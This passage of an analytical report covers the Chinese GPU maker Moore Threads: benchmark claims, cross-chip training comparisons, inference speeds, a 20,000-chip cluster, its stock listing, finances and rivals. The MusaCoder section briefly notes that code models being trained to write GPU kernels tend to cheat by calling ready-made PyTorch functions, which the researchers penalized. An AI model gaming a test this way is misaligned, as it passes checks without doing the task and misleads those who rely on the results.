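The training claim is plausible. At an MFU of 60%, a chip with a 500-TFLOPS peak does 300 TFLOPS of useful work, about 74% of the roughly 405 TFLOPS an H100 does at 41%, which is within the range Meta reported. The calculation also makes 500 TFLOPS in FP16 the more likely of the two readings, although it relies on the company's own MFU figure.

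The claim about long prompts covers only one of the two phases in which a language model handles a request. In that phase, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate. In the next phase, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the conversation from memory, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. A prefill test against the H20 therefore tests that chip at its weakest point, and a decode test could turn out quite differently.

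In its white paper, Moore Threads recommends using the S5000 for prefill and another GPU with high memory bandwidth for decode. The company calls the other GPU only "A*" but says it runs CUDA, which suggests it is an Nvidia chip. This is good advice for a company that owns both kinds of chip, and it suggests that memory bandwidth is not the S5000's strong point.

The 8.1-fold lead in drug docking is much larger than the differences in the other tests, so it may come more from better-tuned software than from the chip.

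### Training the same model on both kinds of chip

The RoboBrain team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that helps robots judge distances, plan movements and track their progress. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) reports that the team trained one version on 512 Nvidia GPUs and another on 1,024 Moore Threads GPUs, using the same 12.4 million examples.

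The final loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, differed by no more than 0.62%. The team then ran both versions on Nvidia hardware to compare their abilities. Both averaged 75.82 on five tests of spatial reasoning in flat images. Results on individual tests varied more:

| Test | Trained on Nvidia | Trained on Moore Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Matching points between two views | 75.40 | 76.30 |
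| Locating objects from complex descriptions | 60.50 | 59.00 |
| Estimating sizes and distances | 73.53 | 78.31 |
| Planning a collision-free path in 3D | 44 | 36 |

Each version scores higher on some tests, as expected from two separate training runs. The settings also differed slightly. For example, the Moore Threads run used a longer learning-rate warm-up in the first stage.

A chip or software library that makes small arithmetic errors can spoil a model without causing a crash. The close match is good evidence that Moore Threads' hardware and software calculated correctly over a full training run of this size. The Academy develops FlagScale, the software that ran the training, so it had an interest in showing that the method works on different chips, but it had less reason than Moore Threads to make this one look good.

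The experiment provides little evidence about speed or cost. The team used twice as many Moore Threads chips, which would make sense if each was slower, but chip counts alone cannot show how much slower. The paper's list of training settings also does not specify which Moore Threads chip was used. The run started from an existing vision-language model and made one pass through the data. Training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters from scratch takes many more chips and much more time, so failures are more likely.

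In a similar check at larger scale, Moore Threads says it trained a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on a 10,000-chip cluster and compared the loss with that from a cluster of "international flagship" chips. It reports a difference of 0.6% over the first 30,000 steps. Outsiders have less information to judge this result than the RoboBrain one, because the company gives neither the individual test scores nor the name of the other chip.

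### MusaCoder and the shortage of tuned code

Moore Threads researchers used the company's chips to work on the code that its porting tool, MUSIFY, leaves programmers to rewrite by hand. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters trained to write GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip.

The researchers first trained the models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a testing system compiled and ran each kernel, checked its answers and measured its speed. The system also penalized models for calling a ready-made PyTorch function instead of writing the kernel, a common way of cheating. Early versions almost always failed at several basic operations, especially variants of convolution, a standard step in image processing, so the team added many more examples of these.

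MusaCoder's 27-billion-parameter model had the best results for correctness and speed on KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks, and on a version of it adapted to MUSA. It beat much larger general models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The 9-billion-parameter model matched or beat the leading closed models.

This is promising for a company with few outside programmers, because a model that writes good MUSA kernels could reduce its dependence on code tuned for Nvidia. However, the benchmark tasks are self-contained, while a production library has to work with many chips, data sizes and software versions. The project also shows that Moore Threads' GPUs can handle the later stages of training a language model, which usually take much less computing than the initial training.

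### Running a finished model

Moore Threads often announces that it has adapted a new Chinese model to its chips. In June 2026, it had GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu, running on the S5000 on the day of the model's release, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore's thread is the first to complete the adaptation* (2026). Adapting a model means loading its finished parameters and making sure it runs correctly and quickly. It does not mean the developer trained the model on Moore Threads chips. A few servers are enough, and a failure interrupts some requests rather than weeks of training.

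Moore Threads and the AI infrastructure company SiliconFlow ran the full DeepSeek R1 model on S5000s. Xu reported that each chip processed more than 4,000 prompt tokens per second in prefill and generated more than 1,000 tokens per second in decode. According to the product page, the companies reached these speeds running the model in FP8 on six eight-chip servers, two for prefill and four for decode. The prefill test used prompts of about 4,000 tokens, with an average wait of up to four seconds for the first output token. The decode test used shorter prompts and allowed up to 100 milliseconds per output token.

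At that limit, each user receives about ten tokens per second, and a chip producing 1,000 tokens per second serves about 100 users at once. That is good throughput for a busy chatbot, but the speed per user doesn't support the company's description of "near-zero-latency responses". The prefill result of 4,000 tokens per second is consistent with the estimated chip speed. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, with two calculations per parameter, so this rate requires about 300 TFLOPS.

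The white paper also reports a larger number: one eight-chip server handled 95,920 prompt tokens per second with GLM-5.2, but 90% of those tokens were already cached from earlier requests. The server processed about 9,600 uncached tokens per second, or 1,200 per chip. High cache rates are realistic for coding agents, which repeatedly send the same long history, but much less so for a service that receives a new document with every request.

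### The 20,000-chip cluster

On 6 December 2026 Moore Threads announced its largest delivery to a single cluster, 20,000 S5000s. The customer had installed and powered on all of them, according to the company's filing, *关于面向大模型训练的20,000卡全功能GPU产品交付及智算集群点亮进展的自愿性披露公告* (2026). The customer led the project and ordered the GPUs through server makers and distributors. The cluster will mainly train large models.

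The company did not disclose the customer, location or price, or report any training results. Powering on 20,000 chips is an early step, and keeping them working together for weeks is harder. But the delivery is strong evidence that Moore Threads obtained at least 20,000 advanced chips more than two years after losing access to its earlier suppliers.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what such a cluster could do. In July 2026 Moore Threads demonstrated training for a 236-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on more than 25 trillion tokens, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads packs 256 GPUs into its MTT C256 system* (2026). DeepSeek's 236-billion-parameter model uses 21 billion parameters for each token. With the same design, the estimate is:

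1. **Total calculations:** 6 × 21 billion parameters × 25 trillion tokens = 3.15 × 10²⁴.
2. **Useful speed:** 20,000 chips × 500 TFLOPS × 40% MFU = 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second.
3. **Training time:** 3.15 × 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = about 790,000 seconds, or nine days.

If the cluster lost a tenth of its time to failures and restarts, the run would take ten days. If the S5000's FP16 peak is 250 TFLOPS and the customer trains in that format, the run would take about 20 days. The MFU is the company's figure for a cluster half this size, and it may fall as the cluster grows.

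A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold for a "frontier model" in California's 2025 AI safety law, would take about 290 days at the higher speed without interruptions. The cluster could therefore train a capable mid-sized model quickly, but it is small for frontier training.

Moore Threads has a much larger project with JD Cloud, the cloud business of the online retailer JD.com. On 9 September 2026 it announced that the two would build a cluster of 100,000 GPUs to train JD's JoyAI models and rent computing power to other companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Two days earlier, China's industry ministry had called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more chips. The partners gave no completion date, cost or chip model. In 2025 the head of BIS said Huawei could make 200,000 chips in a year, twice the number planned for this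 cluster.

### Products announced and products delivered

Moore Threads presented most of its current roadmap at its developer conference in December 2025. A year later, its products were at very different stages:

| Product | Purpose | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| MTT S5000 | Training and inference | Delivered in volume |
| AIBOOK, with the Changjiang chip | Laptop for AI developers | On pre-order from December 2025 |
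| MTT C256 | 256 GPUs linked as one system | Demonstrated in July 2026 |
| Lushan | Gaming and graphics | Previewed in November 2026 |
| Huashan | Training and inference | Announced in December 2025 |

The AIBOOK laptop runs a version of Linux and costs 9,999 yuan with 32 GB of memory. Its Changjiang chip, which combines a processor with graphics and AI circuits, can do 50 trillion AI operations per second. A Moore Threads engineer told Jiemian News that the laptop was mainly meant to test the company's software ecosystem and make it easier for partners to try.

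The C256 fits 256 GPUs into two racks and connects every chip to every other through a single layer of networking. Faster connections would help most with mixture-of-experts models, because the chips running them constantly send tokens to one another. This traffic may be one reason the company's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is lower for those models than for dense ones.

Lushan and Huashan will both use a new architecture called Huagang. Moore Threads says Huagang fits 50% more computing power into the same area and is ten times as energy-efficient, but it did not say which chip or number format it used for comparison. Huagang adds FP4, a 4-bit format that could account for part of the gain.

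Moore Threads promises that Lushan will deliver up to 15 times the S80's speed in major games and 50 times in ray tracing, which simulates the path of light. The company may introduce the card at its next developer conference, on 29 and 30 December 2026, according to TechSpot's *Moore Threads teases gaming GPU with up to 64GB of VRAM* (2026). The S80's early drivers are a good reason to wait for independent game tests.

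Huashan matters more for AI. Moore Threads places its performance between Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and Blackwell, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker Moore Threads Unveils AI Chip to Rival Nvidia* (2025). Zhang said it would beat the H100 and its successor, the H200, in computing power, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, but the company withheld the full specifications, the research firm TrendForce reported. Images of the design appear to show two pieces of silicon and room for eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Moore Threads would need a steady supply of that memory to mass-produce Huashan, but US rules restrict sales of the memory to China.

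## Stock market listing, finances and Chinese rivals, 2025–2026

From 2022 to 2024 Moore Threads spent 3.81 billion yuan on research and development, more than six times its revenue. Investors covered the difference, and in 2025 the company sought more money from the stock market.

### From application to trading

On 30 June 2025, the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Moore Threads' application to list on its STAR Market, a board for technology companies. The exchange's listing committee approved the application 88 days later, and the national securities regulator registered the share sale on 30 October. Trading began on 5 December.

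The STAR Market admits unprofitable companies that pass other tests. Moore Threads chose one that requires an expected market value of at least 1.5 billion yuan, revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the latest year, and research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years. Its research spending was 626% of revenue. The revenue condition was harder to meet, and the company would have failed it a year earlier because its 2023 revenue was about 124 million yuan.

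Moore Threads raised 8.0 billion yuan, or 7.58 billion after fees, by selling 70 million new shares at 114.28 yuan each. Existing shareholders sold no shares in the offering. The company plans to spend 2.36 billion yuan on a new chip for AI training and inference, 2.35 billion on a new graphics chip, and 1.86 billion on a chip that combines a processor with AI circuits. The remaining 1.01 billion is working capital. The graphics chip gets almost as much as the AI chip, although graphics now brings in little of the company's revenue.

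### Revenue, losses and customers

| Million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 46 | 124 | 438 | 1,505 | 3,289 |
| Net profit or loss | −1,894 | −1,703 | −1,618 | about −1,000 | 38 |
| Research and development | 1,116 | 1,334 | 1,359 | 1,305 | 1,340 |

Most of Moore Threads' revenue came from graphics products in 2022 and 2023. AI products brought in about 77% of revenue in 2024 and 95% in the first half of 2025, according to the prospectus. Nearly all the growth since 2023 has therefore come from customers buying chips for data centers.

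Moore Threads' five largest customers brought in over 80% of its revenue in every period from 2022 to mid-2025, so a single delivery could change a quarter's results. Revenue was 702 million yuan in the first half of 2025, about 83 million in the third quarter and about 720 million in the fourth. It grew 1,774% year on year in the third quarter of 2026 because the same quarter of 2025 had been so weak. The 319% increase over the first nine months of 2026 is a better measure of the company's growth.

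Moore Threads now names six broad groups of customers, including internet companies, AI developers, telecoms operators and research institutes, according to 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程：第三季度净利润为4926.04万元 同比环比均扭亏为盈* (2026). The article does not give sales for each group. The 20,000-chip cluster suggests that large single orders still matter a lot. One investor quoted a price of 100,000 yuan a card for Chinese AI cards in 2026. At that price, the order would be worth 2 billion yuan, or about 60% of the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year.

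The listing papers also show that Moore Threads had only about 0.3% of its home market in 2024. Its sales were 438 million yuan, while the research firm Frost & Sullivan, whose estimates the company's underwriter used, put total Chinese GPU sales at 163.8 billion yuan.

### Who owns the company

| Type of owner | Shareholder | Before the share sale | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Zhang Jianzhong and entities he controls | 36.36% | 30.94% |
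| State-linked funds | Guosheng Capital (Shanghai) | 4.90% | 4.17% |
| | Shenzhen Capital Group | 1.22% | 1.04% |
| | China Insurance Investment Fund | – | 0.93% |
| State-owned companies | China Mobile, through a fund | 2.12% | 1.81% |
| | Beijing Electronics Holding | – | 0.56% |
| | China Telecom | – | 0.13% |
| Technology companies | Tencent | 0.72% | 0.62% |
| | Lenovo, through a fund | 0.48% | 0.41% |
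| | Meituan | – | 0.08% |
| Venture capital and private partnerships | Shenzhen Minghao | 4.98% | 4.24% |
| | Sequoia China | 4.79% | 4.08% |
| | Peixian Qianyao | 4.25% | 3.62% |

Zhang controls 30.94% of Moore Threads, though his own economic interest is about 11%. His additional control comes from three partnerships he controls, which hold shares for employees, and a voting agreement with Nanjing Shen'ao, the largest single shareholder, through which the four founders hold shares. No other investor controls nearly as much. Zhang has promised not to sell his pre-listing shares for three years.

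Seven state-linked investors bought reserved allocations in the share sale worth about 1.07 billion yuan, or 13% of the money raised. Together they received 2% of the company, which did not give them control. The state's influence probably comes more from its role as regulator and customer than from these shares, although several shareholders also belong to groups that buy computing equipment, such as China Mobile and China Telecom, which both run large data centers.

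By September 2026 the ten largest holders of freely tradable shares included Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and the Swiss bank UBS, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). Morgan Stanley had the largest holding of the four, at less than 0.2% of the company. The Entity List doesn't stop American banks from owning the company's shares.

### The share price

The shares closed their first day of trading at 600.5 yuan, about 425% above the offer price. That valued Moore Threads at 282 billion yuan, or more than 640 times its 2024 revenue. At the offer price, the multiple was 122, compared with 35 for Nvidia and 478 for Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer.

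Lock-up rules left only 6.25% of the company's shares tradable. In the online part of the offering, investors applied for roughly 2,750 times as many shares as were available. Those who missed out had to buy in the market, where the exchange sets no price limits on a new STAR Market share for its first five trading days.

Investors also had few other Chinese GPU stocks to buy when Moore Threads listed. Chinese media called it the country's first GPU stock, which was only loosely true because Jingjia Micro, a maker of graphics chips, was already listed. MetaX, a Shanghai company that designs GPUs for AI, joined the STAR Market on 17 December and rose almost 700% on its first day. Biren followed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026.

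Moore Threads' market value peaked at more than 440 billion yuan. The company warned that its shares had risen sharply while it was still losing money and its new products had not earned anything yet. On 7 September 2026, the first large group of locked-up shares became tradable, increasing the number in circulation by 85%. The price fell 20% that day, the most the exchange allows, to 415.49 yuan. An investor told Tencent Technology, a Chinese news outlet, that institutions that had bought shares at the offer price would naturally sell while they still had a large profit.

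The price lost another third over the next three months, so the new supply of shares doesn't fully explain the fall. Another investor blamed the products, telling the same outlet that Chinese AI cards were too expensive for their performance. The shares also fell after the US announced its November 2026 rule, even though the rule's limits on rented Nvidia chips could send customers to Chinese suppliers. On 4 December the shares closed at 272.57 yuan, valuing the company at 128.1 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *摩尔线程全功能GPU产品首次在单体智算集群层面实现2万卡批量交付* (2026). That was 55% below the first day's close but still more than twice the offer price.

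A much larger release of shares is due on 7 December, when 47 holders, including Sequoia, Tencent and the state-linked funds, will be free to sell 39.55% of the company. Some have very large gains. Peixian Qianyao paid about 1.9 million yuan in 2020 for a stake worth 4.6 billion yuan at the 4 December price. China Mobile's fund says it has no plans to sell for now. Several other state-linked holders say they will keep their shares and that any future sales will be orderly, but Moore Threads has not published any binding commitment from them. The company plans to buy back 500 million to 1 billion yuan of its own shares.

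### A first profit and a shrinking cash pile

Moore Threads had told investors it might become profitable in 2027 at the earliest. In the first half of 2026 it nearly broke even, losing 11.56 million yuan on revenue of 1.736 billion yuan. It then made a profit of 49 million yuan in the third quarter, which put it in profit for the first nine months of the year.

That profit depends on income from outside the main business. Without one-off items, Moore Threads lost 131 million yuan over the nine months. 卜 points out in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈* that the company's operating costs were slightly higher than its revenue, and that investment gains and other income made up the difference. In the third quarter alone, the company made a profit of 20 million yuan without one-off items.

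Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products. It fell from 69% in the first half of 2025 to 57% a year later, and most of the drop came in a single quarter:

| 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin | Gross profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 737 | 67% | 496 |
| Second quarter | 999 | 49% | 492 |
| Third quarter | 1,552 | 50% | 778 |

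Moore Threads' sales rose by a third from the first quarter to the second, but its gross profit fell slightly. Tencent Technology attributed the fall to more expensive high-bandwidth memory and to the company's growing sales of complete clusters. Both explanations are plausible, since a cluster includes servers and network equipment that Moore Threads buys from others and usually resells at a lower margin than it earns on its own chips. The company doesn't publish margins by product, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. If memory is the main cause, US export controls may be partly responsible.

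Cash is a bigger concern than profit. Operations used 3.31 billion yuan in cash in the first nine months of 2026. Inventory grew by 2.03 billion yuan over that time and advance payments to suppliers by about 0.8 billion, while unpaid customer bills grew by less than 0.6 billion. Most of the money therefore went into obtaining chips and parts. Zhang told investors on 1 December that the company had begun moving its supply chain to China in 2023.

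Cambricon's inventory also rose, by 136% over the same nine months, and its advance payments roughly quadrupled. This suggests an industry-wide shortage, or at least widespread fear of one, more than a problem specific to Moore Threads. The inventory could be valuable if foundries cut deliveries again, but chips lose value quickly when a better generation arrives.

### The Hong Kong plan

At the end of September, Moore Threads had 5.39 billion yuan in cash, 41% less than at the start of the year. Its operations would use that up in about 15 months at the average rate of the previous nine months. The company could slow its buying or sell down its inventory, so it is in no immediate danger, but it has good reason to look for more money.

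On 9 August 2026, Moore Threads' board approved a plan to issue shares in Hong Kong. *科创板上市八个月后 摩尔线程筹划赴香港IPO* (苗, 2026) reports that the official reasons were international expansion, recruitment and better governance. *摩尔线程拟赴港上市 上半年营收同比增长147%* (财新网, 2026) gives a more convincing explanation, that the company is building up capital to compete for manufacturing capacity and internet customers.

When Moore Threads announced its plan to issue H shares and list in Hong Kong, it still needed approval from shareholders and regulators and had not decided the size or timing of the offering, according to 钛媒体's *摩尔线程：筹划发行H股股票并在港交所主板上市*. The company would have 24 months from the shareholders' approval to complete the listing. MetaX had announced a similar plan in June.

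### How Beijing creates demand

Fast listing approval lets chip designers raise money sooner to develop products. Chinese officials have also helped them find customers by discouraging purchases from Nvidia. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centers could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so the exact terms are uncertain.

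A security certification for the S5000's chip may help Moore Threads sell to the government. For ordinary computer processors, purchasing guidelines have already steered government agencies since the end of 2023 toward those that a state testing center lists as "safe and reliable". Certification does not measure a chip's speed, but it makes the chip a less risky choice for officials.

In September 2026, China's industry ministry issued a plan that calls for 9,800 EFLOPS (9.8 billion TFLOPS) of AI computing power by 2030. Frost & Sullivan put the 2024 total at 438 EFLOPS, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. Reaching the target would take almost 20 million S5000s, at an estimated 500 TFLOPS each. The investor who called Chinese cards too expensive thought that orders from local computing centers could support companies like Moore Threads if internet companies stopped paying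 the chipmakers' prices.

Chinese companies supplied more than half of the roughly 2 million AI accelerators shipped to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC. Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%. If Moore Threads' cards sold for 100,000 yuan each, its revenue for those six months would equal about 17,000 cards, or just under 1% of the total. That estimate would rise if some cards were cheaper and fall if some of the revenue came from servers and other equipment.

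Huawei's share works out to about 560,000 chips in six months, compared with the US estimate of at most 200,000 for all of 2025. Sales from inventory and different counting methods may explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that Huawei's output has grown quickly or that the estimate was too low.

### Moore Threads and its Chinese rivals

| Company | Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit or loss (million yuan) | Type of chip | Main customers |
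|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | – | Not published for AI chips | Not published for AI chips | AI-specific (Ascend) | Telecoms operators, internet companies, state bodies |
| Cambricon | First nine months of 2026 | 9,526 | 3,715 | AI-specific | Internet companies, telecoms operators, finance |
| Moore Threads | First nine months of 2026 | 3,289 | 38 | Full-function GPU | Internet and AI companies, telecoms operators, computing centers |
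| MetaX | First nine months of 2026 (forecast) | 2,541 to 3,106 | 587 to 717 | GPU mainly for computing | Public computing centers, telecoms operators |
| Biren | 2024 | 337 | −1,538 | GPU for computing only | Data centers, telecoms operators |

Huawei is the hardest to compare because its accounts combine AI chips with much larger businesses in phones and telecoms equipment. It ships far more chips than the others. It also sells its own servers, network equipment and cloud services, so it can offer a customer a complete data center.

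Cambricon has nearly three times Moore Threads' revenue and a profit margin of 39%, compared with about 1% for Moore Threads. One reason may be that Cambricon concentrates on AI chips, while Moore Threads also pays to develop graphics chips and game drivers. Moore Threads still spends 41% of its revenue on research. That spending could pay off if demand grows for chips that combine AI with graphics, but so far its customers have mostly paid for AI computing, which Cambricon also sells.

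Moore Threads has done better against MetaX. Its revenue was more than a third below MetaX's in the first nine months of 2025, but in the same period of 2026 it was above the top of MetaX's forecast. MetaX was more profitable over those nine months of 2026, but it earned almost all of that profit in the first half and expected a third-quarter result between a loss of 25 million yuan and a profit of 105 million. Biren's figures are too old to compare the companies' current size, but in 2024, before either company listed, its revenue was about three-quarters of Moore Threads'.

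Analysts at the brokerage Guotai Haitong expect Moore Threads' revenue to rise from 5.2 billion yuan in 2026 to 30 billion in 2028. In a note of 5 December, they valued the shares at 663 yuan, more than twice the market price. To earn 30 billion yuan at 100,000 yuan a card, the company would have to deliver about 300,000 cards in 2028, 15 times the number in its largest cluster so far. It would need customers for that many cards, and a foundry and memory suppliers able to support their production.
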